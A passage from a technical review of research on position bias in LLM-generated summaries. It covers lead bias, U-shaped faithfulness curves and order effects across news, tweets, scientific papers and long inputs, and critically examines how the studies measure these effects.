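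*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) splits each source into thirds and counts how many summaries resemble the first third more than the middle third by a margin of at least 0.05. A high count may reflect a biased model or sources that open with important content.

### Changing the order of the sources

Reordering the input tests for position bias without requiring a judgment about what a good summary would contain. Separate articles can go in any order, so a summary that changes systematically with their order shows position bias. Shuffling the sentences of a single document is a rougher test but can still be informative. *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization* (2024) reports that GPT-4 still favoured the beginning of shuffled financial reports, while Claude 2 seemed to find the important content wherever it had moved.

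Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, applied the test to 120 American news articles on abortion. Ma sorted them into 40 triplets, each with one article supporting abortion rights, one neutral and one opposed, all of similar length. Ma gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, every triplet in all six possible orders and asked it to write a neutral overview of 150 to 220 words that represented all sides fairly. Ma compared each overview with each of its three sources on three measures. ROUGE-L measures how many words appear in the same order in both texts. BERTScore compares the meanings of words in context, so a paraphrase can score well. SummaC estimates how far the source supports the statements in the overview. The table shows the percentage of variation in each score explained by the article's position in the input.

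| Measure | Supportive articles | Neutral articles | Opposed articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 7.2 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.1 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| SummaC | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.9 |

Only the three BERTScore effects were statistically significant. An article scored between 0.021 and 0.038 higher in first place than in second or third, so the overview leaned towards the first article. Scores in second and third (last) place did not differ significantly.

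Ma concludes that the model adopts the vocabulary and line of argument of whichever article it reads first, which would raise BERTScore without affecting factual support. However, the evidence that the measures differ is weaker than it looks. The analysis treats the 240 scores for each stance as independent, although every article contributes six of them, so ordinary differences between articles count as noise. Comparing each article's scores across positions would probably have been more sensitive, and ROUGE-L only narrowly missed significance for the supportive articles (p = 0.055 after correction). It is also unclear what a rise of 0.03 in BERTScore would mean to a reader, and the result covers only one model, one prompt and one topic.

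A larger experiment on political news found no significant effect of article order. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, had 13 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families summarize 181 news events, each covered by three to nine articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They compared summaries made with a left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning article first against summaries made with the articles in random order. None of the 195 tests on five fairness measures showed a significant difference, and ROUGE-1 usually changed by less than 0.02.

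This contradicts Ma's finding less than it seems to, because the measures could easily miss the effect. Huang and colleagues compare each summary with every source article but report a single ROUGE score for each model and order, so a summary that moves towards one article and away from another can leave that score unchanged. One of their fairness measures is the gap between the most and least represented political leanings, which is the same whether a summary is 60 per cent left-leaning or 60 per cent right-leaning, if the other shares match. The tests also appear to have been insensitive, since chance alone should push about ten of the 195 p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05, and none fell below it. The study makes a large effect of order unlikely for these models, but it is weak evidence against a small shift towards the first article.

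Order had a much larger effect on summaries of tweets. Olabisi and Agrawal (2024), in *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization*, used 25 topics with 90 tweets each, 30 in each of three varieties of English that the dataset labels African-American, Hispanic-aligned and White-aligned. Seven models wrote five-sentence summaries of the tweets, which were either mixed or arranged in blocks with one group first. The table shows the average similarity between the summaries and each group's tweets. The gap is the difference in similarity between the most and least similar groups, averaged over the models.

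| Order of the tweets | White-aligned | African-American | Hispanic-aligned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-aligned first | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| African-American first | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Hispanic-aligned first | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Mixed | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.04 |

The summaries most resembled the tweets of whichever group came first in the input. Standard quality scores hardly changed (ROUGE-L stayed at 0.14 or 0.15), so a developer who checked only quality would not have noticed the bias.

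The gap varied widely between models. BART and PRIMERA, both older models built for summarisation or similar tasks, had gaps of 0.15 to 0.23 when the tweets came in blocks. GPT-3.5 had a gap of 0.12 with the White-aligned tweets first but only 0.02 with the African-American tweets first. Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model of the seven, had a gap of 0.05 or 0.06 in every order, including the mixed one. Its summaries were always slightly closer to the White-aligned tweets, a bias that did not depend on position.

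Olabisi and Agrawal recommend mixing the tweets, which takes little effort. Mixing would balance the groups even if a model read only the first thirty tweets, since about ten would come from each group. A small gap between groups therefore doesn't show that a model uses the whole input. Olabisi and Agrawal also checked how much the summaries overlapped with tweets at each position in the mixed input and found no noticeable preference for the opening. They infer that the models favour early text mainly when neighbouring tweets share a dialect, though this conclusion is tentative because it rests on only 25 topics.

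Apart from the financial reports and the longer meetings, these inputs are at most a few thousand words long. For longer sources, Wan and colleagues find a U-shaped curve in faithfulness, with summaries more faithful to the beginning and end of the source than to the middle.

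## Summaries as the input grows

Wan and colleagues measured how faithfully models summarise each part of inputs of about 800 to 88,000 words. The curve of faithfulness by position changes shape as the inputs get longer, but the collections also differ in kind, so the effect of length is hard to isolate.

### Assigning each sentence to a document

Their scores come from MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter fact-checking model that judges how well each document supports each sentence of a summary. To keep faithfulness separate from coverage, Wan and colleagues count only a sentence's highest score and assign the sentence to the document that produced it. If a sentence scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3 against five documents, it counts towards the third document with a score of 0.9. A low value at a position then means that the sentences assigned there are poorly supported, however many there are.

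Taking the maximum can cause a sentence that correctly combines facts from two documents to fail, because neither document supports all of it. It also gives an unsupported sentence more chances to pass by mistake as the number of documents grows. If MiniCheck wrongly accepted such a sentence 5 per cent of the time for each document, and its mistakes were independent, the sentence would pass 23 per cent of the time with five documents and 40 per cent with ten. Comparing scores from inputs with different numbers of documents is therefore risky.

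Wan and colleagues chose this method by comparing automatic scores with human judgments on eight collections of long texts. MiniCheck with the maximum rule reached a balanced accuracy of 63.3 per cent, where guessing would give 50. GPT-4o reached 64.1 per cent when it received the whole source at once, but its accuracy shifted by up to 7.8 points when the order of the documents changed. This sensitivity to order makes it a poor tool for measuring position bias, so Wan and colleagues recommend scoring one document at a time.

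A checker that scores 63 per cent makes many errors, but if these are equally common at every position, they flatten the curve without changing its shape. Wan and colleagues got curves of the same shape with SuperPAL, a model trained to match summary sentences to source sentences.

### Faithfulness at each position

GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, two Llama 3.1 models and two Mixtral models summarised 100 inputs from each of the first five collections in the table. For the sixth, Wan and colleagues reused summaries by GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro that Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) had generated for the *Summary of a Haystack* (SummHay) test.

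| Collection | Input | Words | Faithfulness over position |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiXScience | 5 abstracts of scientific papers | 800 | Lead bias or U |
| PubMed | 5 sections of a medical paper | 2,900 | U |
| MultiNews | 5 news articles | 4,900 | U |
| ArXiv | 5 sections of a scientific paper | 5,800 | U |
| DiverseSumm | 10 articles on one news event | 7,600 | Roughly linear |
| SummHay | 100 conversations or news articles | 87,900 | Depends on the model |

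Wan and colleagues describe the MultiXScience curve as a U in their main discussion but as mostly lead bias in an appendix. There they suggest that lead bias is an early stage of the U, and that the U appears once inputs are long enough. The first four rows fit this idea, but DiverseSumm doesn't, since its inputs are longer than ArXiv's and its curve is closer to a straight line. Wan and colleagues attribute this partly to the task, because their DiverseSumm prompt asked for a synthesis across the articles. The curve also varies by model. Mixtral had a strong lead bias on ArXiv, where most models had a U. On SummHay, GPT-4o and Claude were least faithful to the middle documents, while Gemini was most faithful to them, though its average score was lower.

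Differences in content could also explain the U-shaped curve on scientific papers. The middle of a paper usually holds its methods and results, which are full of details that are easy to get wrong, while the introduction and conclusion tend to state the main points plainly. A model with no position bias could therefore produce a U on ArXiv and PubMed. To rule this out, researchers have to move the same text to different positions in the input.

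### Moving the important documents

In their second experiment, Wan and colleagues ranked the documents in each input by similarity to a reference summary and put the most important ones at the front, middle or back. With five documents ranked from 1 (most important) to 5, the front order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the middle order is 4, 2, 1, 3, 5. GPT-4o then summarised each version. The table shows the faithfulness of the whole summary, in per cent.

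| Collection | Original order | Important first | Important in the middle | Important last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| PubMed | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| MultiNews | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| MultiXScience | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| SummHay | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

Wan and colleagues conclude that summaries are usually most faithful when the documents are in their original order or the important ones come first. Their scores do not support putting the important documents first, which never gave the best result. On the two collections of papers, ArXiv and PubMed, putting them in the middle scored highest. The differences there are too small to mean much, because each score covers roughly 700 to 850 summary sentences, which gives a standard error of about one point when 91 per cent of the sentences pass. Still, the scores give no sign that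 GPT-4o neglects the middle of a paper, which makes it more likely that the earlier U-shaped curve came from what the middle sections contain.

The evidence for a weak middle comes from MultiNews and MultiXScience, whose documents have no natural order. On MultiXScience, the middle placement lowered scores by 8 points compared with the original order, while the front placement lowered them by 2.5 and the back by 1.9. Wan and colleagues also report that the middle placement changes scores the most on average, but they average the size of the changes regardless of direction, and on ArXiv and PubMed the scores rose.

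SummHay shows the largest effect. GPT-4o's faithfulness score was 62.7 with the important documents first, 84.6 with them last, and between the two with them in the middle. This steady rise is the pattern of distance-based bias rather than a U-shaped curve.

### Two U-shaped curves

In their third experiment, Wan and colleagues asked each model to summarise one document, then two, and so on up to the full input. At each step they scored the whole summary's faithfulness to the documents the model had received so far. They left out SummHay because of the cost. On MultiXScience, faithfulness fell as the input grew, which they interpret as lead bias. On PubMed and ArXiv, it fell at first and then rose again. On MultiNews, it rose steadily for most models.

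The fall and rise on PubMed and ArXiv is also a U, but it shows how the faithfulness of whole summaries changes with input length. The U over position shows how faithfulness varies within one input, depending on which document position the sentences are assigned to. Either U can occur without the other. A model could be weakest on the middle document at every length while its overall score fell steadily, or it could treat all positions equally and still do worse with three documents than with one or five.

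Wan and colleagues suggest that models "switch modes" at a certain length and begin to concentrate on the last documents. The experiment shows that faithfulness can recover as a paper gets longer, but it gives only one score for each length, so it can't show which part of the paper the recovery comes from. A position curve at every length would show this, ideally with the sections in shuffled order.

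Other causes could produce the same recovery. The sections arrived in their natural order, so the last ones probably included the conclusion, which is easy to summarise accurately. The maximum rule also gives each sentence one more document to match at every step. No single threshold in words fits the results. ArXiv sections average about 1,200 words, so faithfulness there was still falling as the input grew from about 1,200 to 2,300 words. MultiNews articles average about 1,000 words, and faithfulness for most models was already rising between one article and two. If a switch exists, it must depend on the kind of text as well as its length.

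### Where summaries get their content

In *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models*, Ravaut, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked which parts of the source a summary draws on. They tested six models (Flan-UL2, Llama-2 in two sizes, XGen-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5) on ten collections, five of them with long inputs such as government reports and television transcripts. They left Flan-UL2 out of the long-input tests because it performed so badly.

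Researchers located the two-word sequences of each summary in the source. In most collections, human summaries drew more on the opening of the source than on later parts. The models' summaries favored the opening even more strongly, including on Reddit posts, where the human summaries did not. However, most of these models could not fit the long sources into their context windows, so part of this effect reflects text they never received.

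For this reason, Ravaut and colleagues repeated the analysis on only the visible part of each source. They divided this text into tenths and matched each summary to the source sentences that shared the most words with it. The first and last tenths were heavily over-represented, and on PubMed and the television transcripts every model produced a clear U-shaped curve. This is good evidence for an effect of position, because the end of the visible text often had no special importance. A transcript averages about 10,000 tokens, so a model with a 4,000-token window typically receives only the first 40 per cent, and the last tenth of that comes from somewhere in the middle of the episode.

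Two controlled experiments used sets of five news articles or seven scientific abstracts. In the first experiment, one document was labeled as relevant, the rest came from an unrelated input, and the prompt asked for a summary of the relevant document alone. Scores dropped when that document was neither first nor last, though the best position varied by model. Flan-UL2 did best when it came last, XGen and Mistral when it came first, and Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 when it came first or last. When GPT-3.5 judged its own summaries, their coherence stayed high at every position, but their informativeness and support in the source followed a U-shaped curve, so a reader could not have detected the problem from the quality of the writing.

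In the second experiment, Ravaut and colleagues kept the first and last documents and replaced everything between them with unrelated text. Llama-2 13B retained 98 per cent of its average score on the scientific abstracts and 86 per cent on the news articles. They take this as a sign that models largely ignore the middle. But the model also retained 98 and 94 per cent, respectively, when it received only the first and last documents. Matching the reference summaries may therefore have required little from the middle documents. The scientific abstracts are also a weak test, because Llama-2 13B's summaries shared only 4.8 per cent of two-word sequences with the references even when it had all seven documents.

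MiddleSum tests how well models summarize the middle of natural documents. It contains 225 long inputs in which no sentence that matches the reference summary occurs in the first 1,200 words. There are 50 inputs each from ArXiv, PubMed, MultiNews and a collection of government reports, and 25 television transcripts. The models did worse on MiddleSum than on random samples of the same collections. GPT-3.5's ROUGE-2, for example, was 17.9 on government reports in general and 16.2 on those in MiddleSum. However, inputs whose relevant sentences start late also tend to be longer. The government reports in MiddleSum average 13,300 words, compared with 8,400 in the full collection, and the news inputs average 5,900 words, compared with 2,100. Part of the drop must therefore come from length and, for models with small context windows, from important text that was cut off.

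Ravaut and colleagues also truncated sources to between 2,000 and 12,000 tokens and found that scores levelled off at about 4,000, with Mistral's falling beyond that. They concluded that open models did not need longer context windows for summarisation. That conclusion suited the models of 2023, and it depends on the most important content coming early in the source.

### A hundred documents at once

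Laban and colleagues avoided having to decide what is important in the sources by generating them from a planned list of facts. Each SummHay input contains about 100 generated documents and averages 93,000 tokens. A language model first makes up the specific facts, such as a student recommending a meditation app for 15 minutes each morning, and each fact then appears in at least five documents. The tested model receives a question about one subtopic and answers it in bullet points that cite their source documents.

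The main measure, the joint score, multiplies how fully the summary covers each fact by how accurately it cites the documents that contain it, then averages over the facts. Suppose a summary covers the first of three facts fully with a citation score of 0.29, half covers the second with a score of 0.73, and misses the third. The joint score is (100 × 0.29 + 50 × 0.73 + 0) / 3 = 21.8. To test position, Laban and colleagues moved all the documents relevant to a question to the front or the back of the input.

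| Model | Relevant first | Relevant last | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.8 | 24.1 | 11.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20.4 | 28.0 | 18.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.1 | 38.9 | 37.9 |

GPT-4o and Claude did best with the relevant documents last, and Gemini with them first. Laban and colleagues say this confirms the "lost in the middle" effect, but they did not test putting the relevant documents in the middle. All three models scored lowest when the documents were in random order. Random order puts many relevant documents in the middle, but it also scatters them, and models may use and cite documents better when they are grouped together.

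The joint score depends heavily on citations. When GPT-4o received the full input instead of just the most relevant documents, its coverage fell modestly, from 77 to 66, but its citation score fell from 55 to 16. The position results may therefore reflect how well the model keeps track of document numbers more than how well it chooses content. Even so, GPT-4o's best placement was also the back in Wan and colleagues' faithfulness scores. Its worst placement was random order by the joint score and the front by faithfulness.

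### Summarising piece by piece

If a model makes little use of the middle of a long input, one remedy is to give it shorter inputs. Hierarchical summarising splits the source into blocks, summarises each, and then summarises the summaries. Incremental summarising goes through the blocks in order and updates a running summary with each one. Both methods also need less computation than a single pass over a long source, because the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the input length.

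Ravaut and colleagues tried both on MiddleSum with blocks of 1,500 words. They also tried a simpler remedy, adding a sentence to the prompt that asks the model to pay attention to the middle section as well. The table gives ROUGE-2, the overlap in two-word sequences with the human summary.

| Model | Window (tokens) | Standard | Prompt about the middle | Hierarchical | Incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
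| Llama-2 7B | 4,000 | 10.96 | 10.70 | 11.33 | 12.56 |
| Llama-2 13B | 4,000 | 11.07 | 10.82 | 10.24 | 11.90 |
| XGen-7B | 8,000 | 8.92 | 9.79 | 9.87 | 9.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 8,000 | 7.16 | 6.20 | 10.78 | 10.15 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16,000 | 12.33 | 12.17 | 8.59 | 12.04 |

The prompt about the middle helped only XGen. Each of the four open models improved with at least one form of summarising in pieces, Mistral the most, while GPT-3.5 got worse. The hierarchical method helped every open model on scientific papers, and Ravaut and colleagues suggest that papers suit it because they are already divided into sections. On news, it clearly hurt Llama-2 and GPT-3.5.

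Wan and colleagues tried the same two methods with GPT-4o on their five shorter collections and found that both made summaries less faithful than a plain prompt did, as did a third method, in which the model summarises the documents in different orders and then combines the results. Incremental summarising also introduced its own bias on ArXiv, PubMed and DiverseSumm. The model tended either to keep what it had written about the first document or to replace it with material from the latest, so some positions had no summary sentences assigned to them.

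The two studies disagree partly because they measure different things. A summary can share more words with a human summary and still contain more errors. But the window sizes probably matter more. MiddleSum inputs average about 11,000 tokens, so the standard method cut off much of the source for the open models, while the piecewise methods gave them all of it. Their gains may show only that reading the whole source is better than reading part of it. GPT-3.5 could fit most of the inputs and got no overall benefit from the piecewise methods, as Wan and colleagues also found for GPT-4o. The government reports are the only part of MiddleSum whose average length, about 17,500 tokens, exceeds GPT-3.5's window. On these, incremental summarising raised GPT-3.5's ROUGE-2 from 16.2 to 18.5 but lowered a score based on matching facts. Piecewise summarising is therefore sensible when the source does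 not fit in the window, but there is little evidence that it corrects position bias when the source does fit.

Wan and colleagues tested prompts to focus on the top, middle or bottom documents, with mixed results. The prompt to focus on the middle made GPT-4o more faithful to the middle document on ArXiv and DiverseSumm. However, faithfulness to the middle document improved most with the top prompt on PubMed and with the bottom prompt on DiverseSumm. The top prompt also raised faithfulness to the last document on four of the five collections. Since the improvements often appeared somewhere other than the place named in the prompt, the wording probably changes the summary in some general way and offers little control over position.

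### Tests of newer models

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, most of them newer, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 150 novels averaging 147,000 tokens. The study compared the models' summaries with Wikipedia's plot summaries by matching each summary sentence to the chapters it describes. The language model GPT-OSS-120B did the matching one chapter at a time, so that any position bias in the matcher could not affect the result. Against human annotations of four novels, it scored 80 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed and false matches.

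The models' summaries gave more coverage to the endings of the novels than the human writers' summaries did. This agrees with the preference for late documents that GPT-4o and Claude showed on SummHay.

Length and memory could also contribute to the difference. The human summaries average 38 sentences, for novels that average 32 chapters. Most models write shorter summaries, so they have to leave out more. Gemini 3.1 Pro averages 26 sentences and the smallest model 9, while GPT-5.4, one of two exceptions, averages 49. The novels are also in the public domain, so the models have probably seen them in training, and anything they recall from training has no position in the input. When Hicke and colleagues gave the models only the title and author, the models still wrote about 17 sentences on average.

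Other recent tests measure only the effect of length. *Gavel* (2026) tested 12 models on summaries of legal cases and found that scores fell as cases got longer, even for models with million-token context windows. The main failure was omission. For the longest cases, most of the commercial models wrote 500 to 800 words, while human summaries average about 1,200. In *MMLDSum-LLM* (2026), a test on long documents with images, the overlap between Doubao-Seed-1.6's summaries and the reference summaries fell from 0.40 at up to 16,000 tokens to 0.34 at 64,000. Both results are consistent with the recovery in faithfulness that Wan and colleagues saw on papers, because a summary can omit more of its source and still be accurate in what it includes.

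The clearest test of how models of this generation treat the middle of an input uses video. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs*, Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) gave nine models two or four short videos at a time, rotated their order so that each video appeared once in every position, and asked for a summary of each. One index measured preference between early and late videos, and another measured the difference between the middle and the ends. The second is necessary because a U-shaped curve can leave the first at zero. For example, InternVL3.5-14B had an early-late index of 0.07 per cent on one set of videos, although its coverage of the middle videos was 2.65 points lower than that of the first and last.

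A smaller model from the same family, InternVL3.5-8B, covered the middle videos less well in all six of the four-video tests, by up to 4.5 points. GPT-5.4 did so in two of the six tests and Gemini 3.1 Pro in three, and their gaps were at most about two points in either direction. With 27 groups of videos in each test, gaps that small could easily be due to chance.

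## Matching summaries to sources by meaning

Any curve showing where a summary's content comes from depends on the method used to match each summary sentence to its source. Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Lost After All* that the usual method, counting shared words, creates much of the position bias that earlier studies reported. They attribute most of the rest to how people write documents, as in news stories that put the most important facts first. On this view, the U-shaped curve in summaries is mostly a measurement error, and models use the middle well when it contains something worth including.

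### Tracing a summary sentence to its source

Ravaut and colleagues traced summaries to their sources by matching two-word sequences, or bigrams. This works when a summary copies its source but not when it paraphrases. In *Source Identification in Abstractive Summarization*, Suhara and Alikaniotis (2024) found that 83 per cent of the bigrams in human-written XSum summaries and 50 per cent of those in CNN/Daily Mail summaries do not appear in the article. The bigrams that do match may be names or stock phrases, which can appear far from the passage being summarized.

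In one XSum example, the summary reports that prominent Liberal Democrats lost three strongholds in the Scottish Highlands and Islands. Human annotators matched it to two sentences of the article. Bigram matching missed both and picked a sentence in which someone says the party should hold its head high. BERTScore picked four sentences, of which only one was correct.

Rahimi and colleagues use a cross-encoder, a small language model that takes a summary sentence and a source sentence together and scores how similar their meanings are. Its attention can therefore compare words across the two sentences, whereas BERTScore processes the two texts separately and compares only the resulting vectors.

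The cross-encoder scores each summary sentence against every source sentence. A selection rule then ranks the scores, finds the largest drop between adjacent scores, and keeps the sentences above the drop that also score at least half a standard deviation above the mean. For scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the largest drop comes after 0.8 and the minimum score is 0.62, so the rule keeps the first two sentences. If no sentence passes, the rule keeps the highest-scoring one, so even an invented summary sentence is matched to a source sentence. In the Liberal Democrat example, the method picked only one of the two correct sentences and no incorrect ones.

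The annotations come from Suhara and Alikaniotis, who hired experts to mark every article sentence that would be useful for writing a given summary. The table compares the sentences chosen by three methods with those the experts marked. Precision is the percentage of a method's chosen sentences that the experts also marked. Distance is the Wasserstein distance between the positions of the two sets of sentences.

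| Method | Precision, XSum | Precision, CNN/Daily Mail | Distance, XSum | Distance, CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigrams | 50 | 59 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| BERTScore | 69 | 72 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Cross-encoder | 78 | 78 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The annotators marked nearly a third of the sentences in the XSum articles, so picking sentences at random would give a precision of about 32 per cent. Bigram matching closes only a quarter of the gap between that and 100 per cent, while the cross-encoder closes two thirds.

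Bigram matching also attributed too little summary content to the openings of the annotated articles and too much to their endings. By itself, this error would hide lead bias and exaggerate the upturn at the end of a curve. But it probably affects human summaries more than model summaries. On CNN/Daily Mail, only 19 per cent of the bigrams in Pegasus's summaries did not appear in the source articles, against 50 per cent in the human summaries. If chat models also copy more than people do, bigram matching spreads the matches for human summaries more widely across the articles and so exaggerates the models' lead bias by comparison.

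For this check, annotators judged 2,000 article-summary pairs, but Suhara and Alikaniotis dropped every pair whose summary could not have been written from the article. That left 1,211 pairs, only 238 of them from XSum, and the articles average 10 to 12 sentences. The cross-encoder's precision is unknown on scientific papers, which have hundreds of sentences, many of them similar to one another.

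A cross-encoder also can't detect when a source sentence influenced a summary without resembling it. On XSum, the best method that Suhara and Alikaniotis tested deletes each source sentence in turn and measures how much less probable the summary becomes for the model that wrote it. When Pegasus received only the sentences marked as sources, its ROUGE-1 score on XSum fell from 53.4 to 48.4, so the unmarked sentences had also influenced its summaries.

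### Short texts

Rahimi and colleagues applied the cross-encoder to five models' summaries of news articles from CNN/Daily Mail and XSum and chat conversations from SAMSum. The table gives the average position of the matched source sentences, where 0 is the start of the text and 1 is the end.

| Summaries by | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
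| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

Every model drew on slightly later material than the human writers did, taking less from the beginning and more from the middle and later sections. This is the opposite of what lead bias or a neglected middle would produce.

The XSum column is the best evidence that the measuring tool matters. Chhabra and colleagues matched sentences mainly by shared words and found that GPT-3.5 relied on the opening of XSum articles far more than human writers did. The cross-encoder reverses that result for the same model and collection. Its result is more credible because it agrees better with the annotators, but the human figure for XSum is uncertain. Annotators judged that only 30 per cent of the human XSum summaries could come entirely from the article, and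 the selection rule assigns a source to the unsupported ones anyway. For CNN/Daily Mail the figure is 88 per cent, so the evidence for the later shift there is stronger.

Rahimi and colleagues call the shift rational and take it as a sign of more balanced reading. But picking sentences at random would be the most balanced, with an average position of 0.5. On all three collections, every model's average falls between that value and the human writers' average. They would also fall in that range if they judged importance a little less accurately than people.

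### Swapping two documents

To separate position from content, Rahimi and colleagues joined two unrelated texts and had each model summarise them in both orders, with 500 pairs per collection. They then compared the average position, within each text, of the sentences the model used. Swapping the texts did not change this average significantly in 27 of 30 comparisons, and chance alone would produce one or two significant results in 30. This is good evidence that a model's preferences within a text hardly depend on what comes before or after it, but it isn't complete, because the average would also stay the same if a model stopped using the middle of a text and took more from both ends.

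The amount taken from each text did change. The table shows how many more source sentences the cross-encoder matched to a text when that text came second instead of first.

| Model | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | +0.74 | +0.60 | −0.01 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.35 | +0.20 | −0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.84 | +0.76 | +0.59 |
| Phi-3-mini | +0.47 | +0.12 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.38 | +0.23 | +0.33 |

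The second text gained in 12 of 15 cases, and 13 of the 15 changes were statistically significant. For Mistral on CNN/Daily Mail, the number of matched sentences rose from 4.58 to 5.42. The pairs are random, so about 54 per cent of the material came from whichever article stood second. Rahimi and colleagues fairly describe such effects as modest, but the content was identical and only its position changed. The prompt probably kept the effects small by labelling the two articles and asking for the key point of each.

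Two texts have no middle, so the swap cannot test for a U-shaped curve. It also may not predict which end a model favours when there are more texts. In video experiments by Xu and colleagues, InternVL3.5-8B strongly favoured the later of two longer leisure videos (an index of +13.9 per cent) but slightly favoured the earlier ones when given four (−1.3 per cent).

### Long documents

The long inputs were scientific papers from ArXiv (about 8,900 tokens on average), government reports (11,000) and sets of news articles from Multi-News (3,000). For these, Rahimi and colleagues report the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. At each point in the input, they compare the share of content that the model and the human summaries have taken from the text up to that point, and the statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. Asterisks mark gaps that are not statistically significant.

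| Model | ArXiv | Government reports | Multi-News |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.123 | 0.017* | 0.022* |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.046 | 0.005* | 0.027 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.119 | 0.077 | 0.216 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.019* | 0.027 | 0.028* |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.026* | 0.033 | 0.028 |

GPT-3.5's summaries differed clearly from the human ones on scientific papers but hardly at all on government reports, which are longer. Length alone therefore does not explain the difference, and Rahimi and colleagues conclude that models adapt to the type of document.

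On scientific papers, however, the difference is U-shaped: the models that diverged most took more from the beginning and the end than the human summaries did. Mistral drew 38 per cent of its content from the opening section, against 27 per cent for the human summaries. According to an appendix, the divergence on ArXiv came from models using too little of the middle sections. The structure of scientific papers cannot explain this, because the human summaries describe the same papers. Phi-3 and Qwen match the human pattern, so not every model shows the U, even on scientific papers.

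The argument that models don't neglect the middle rests mainly on Multi-News. Four of the five models had a median position between 0.44 and 0.47, which Rahimi and colleagues read as substantial use of the middle. But a median near 0.5 shows only that about half the content came from each half of the input. A model that took 30, 15, 10, 15 and 30 per cent of its summary from successive fifths of the input would have a clear U-shaped curve and a median of exactly 0.5.

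Entropy, their second measure, is highest when a summary draws equally on every source:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the summary that comes from each source. Entropy ignores order, so moving the two shares of 30 per cent to the middle would leave it unchanged. A U of this depth also barely lowers it, since the example has an entropy of 2.20 bits, which is 95 per cent of the maximum for five sources. The published figures are hard to interpret. They run from 3.27 to 3.85, but each Multi-News input has at most nine articles, for which the maximum is 3.17 bits. The calculation must have divided the input more finely than by article. Even so, by this measure most models spread their content about as evenly as the human summaries did.

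The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic supports their case better. If the human summaries drew evenly on the input, the U in the example would produce a gap of 0.10, but four of the five models had gaps below 0.03. Those four probably did not neglect the middle of these inputs much more than people did. However, the prompt told the models to summarise each article. The inputs were also split roughly equally by article count, so about a quarter had only one or two articles and therefore no middle article.

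### Results that do not depend on shared words

The objections to word matching apply to only part of the earlier evidence. Ravaut and colleagues found their clearest U-shaped curves by aligning whole sentences on single shared words, not bigrams. This may be less error-prone, since Suhara and Alikaniotis found that ROUGE and BERTScore ranked source sentences almost equally well. Ravaut and colleagues also used word matching to show that summaries matched the human reference less well the later the reference's source sentences appeared in the input, with average rank correlations for ROUGE-2 between −0.10 and −0.32 on long inputs. Two of their other results don't depend on it. In one experiment, they moved a relevant document among irrelevant ones, so they knew where it was, and quality still dropped when it was neither first nor last. The U-shaped curve in faithfulness came from a fact-checking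 model.

Matching by meaning does not always remove position bias, either. Ma found a preference for the first article with BERTScore but no significant one with ROUGE-L. Sun and colleagues used sentence embeddings on conversations and still found a lead bias for GPT-4o on short inputs. On conversations of about 10,000 and 20,000 tokens, the open models showed lead bias in 45 to 55 per cent of cases and recency bias in the rest. A summary that ignored the middle could plausibly produce a similarly balanced split, because control summaries that copied only from the middle came out as 46 to 61 per cent lead bias.

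The age and size of the models also limit how far the results of Rahimi and colleagues extend. Four of the five have between 1 and 7 billion parameters, and the fifth, GPT-3.5-Turbo, dates from 2023. Current models may or may not draw on both the beginning and the end of scientific papers, as these did.

### Two meanings of bias

Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "bias". Chhabra et al. and Rahimi et al. define it as a model's departure from the choices of human writers, while in Ma's experiment it means dependence on order.

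*Towards Order Fairness* (2026) states the requirement of order-independence formally. If a question comes with several texts that have no natural order, then for any two arrangements π and π′ of those texts, every output y should be equally probable:

P(y | q_π) = P(y | q_π′)

This is much stricter than requiring equal average scores. In *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026) gave LLaVA, a model that takes images and text, 191 multiple-choice questions with the options in every order. Its accuracy averaged 46.6 per cent over the orders, but it answered only 28.3 per cent of the questions correctly in all of them. In one case, rearranging the three wrong options changed the model's answer even though the correct option stayed in second place.

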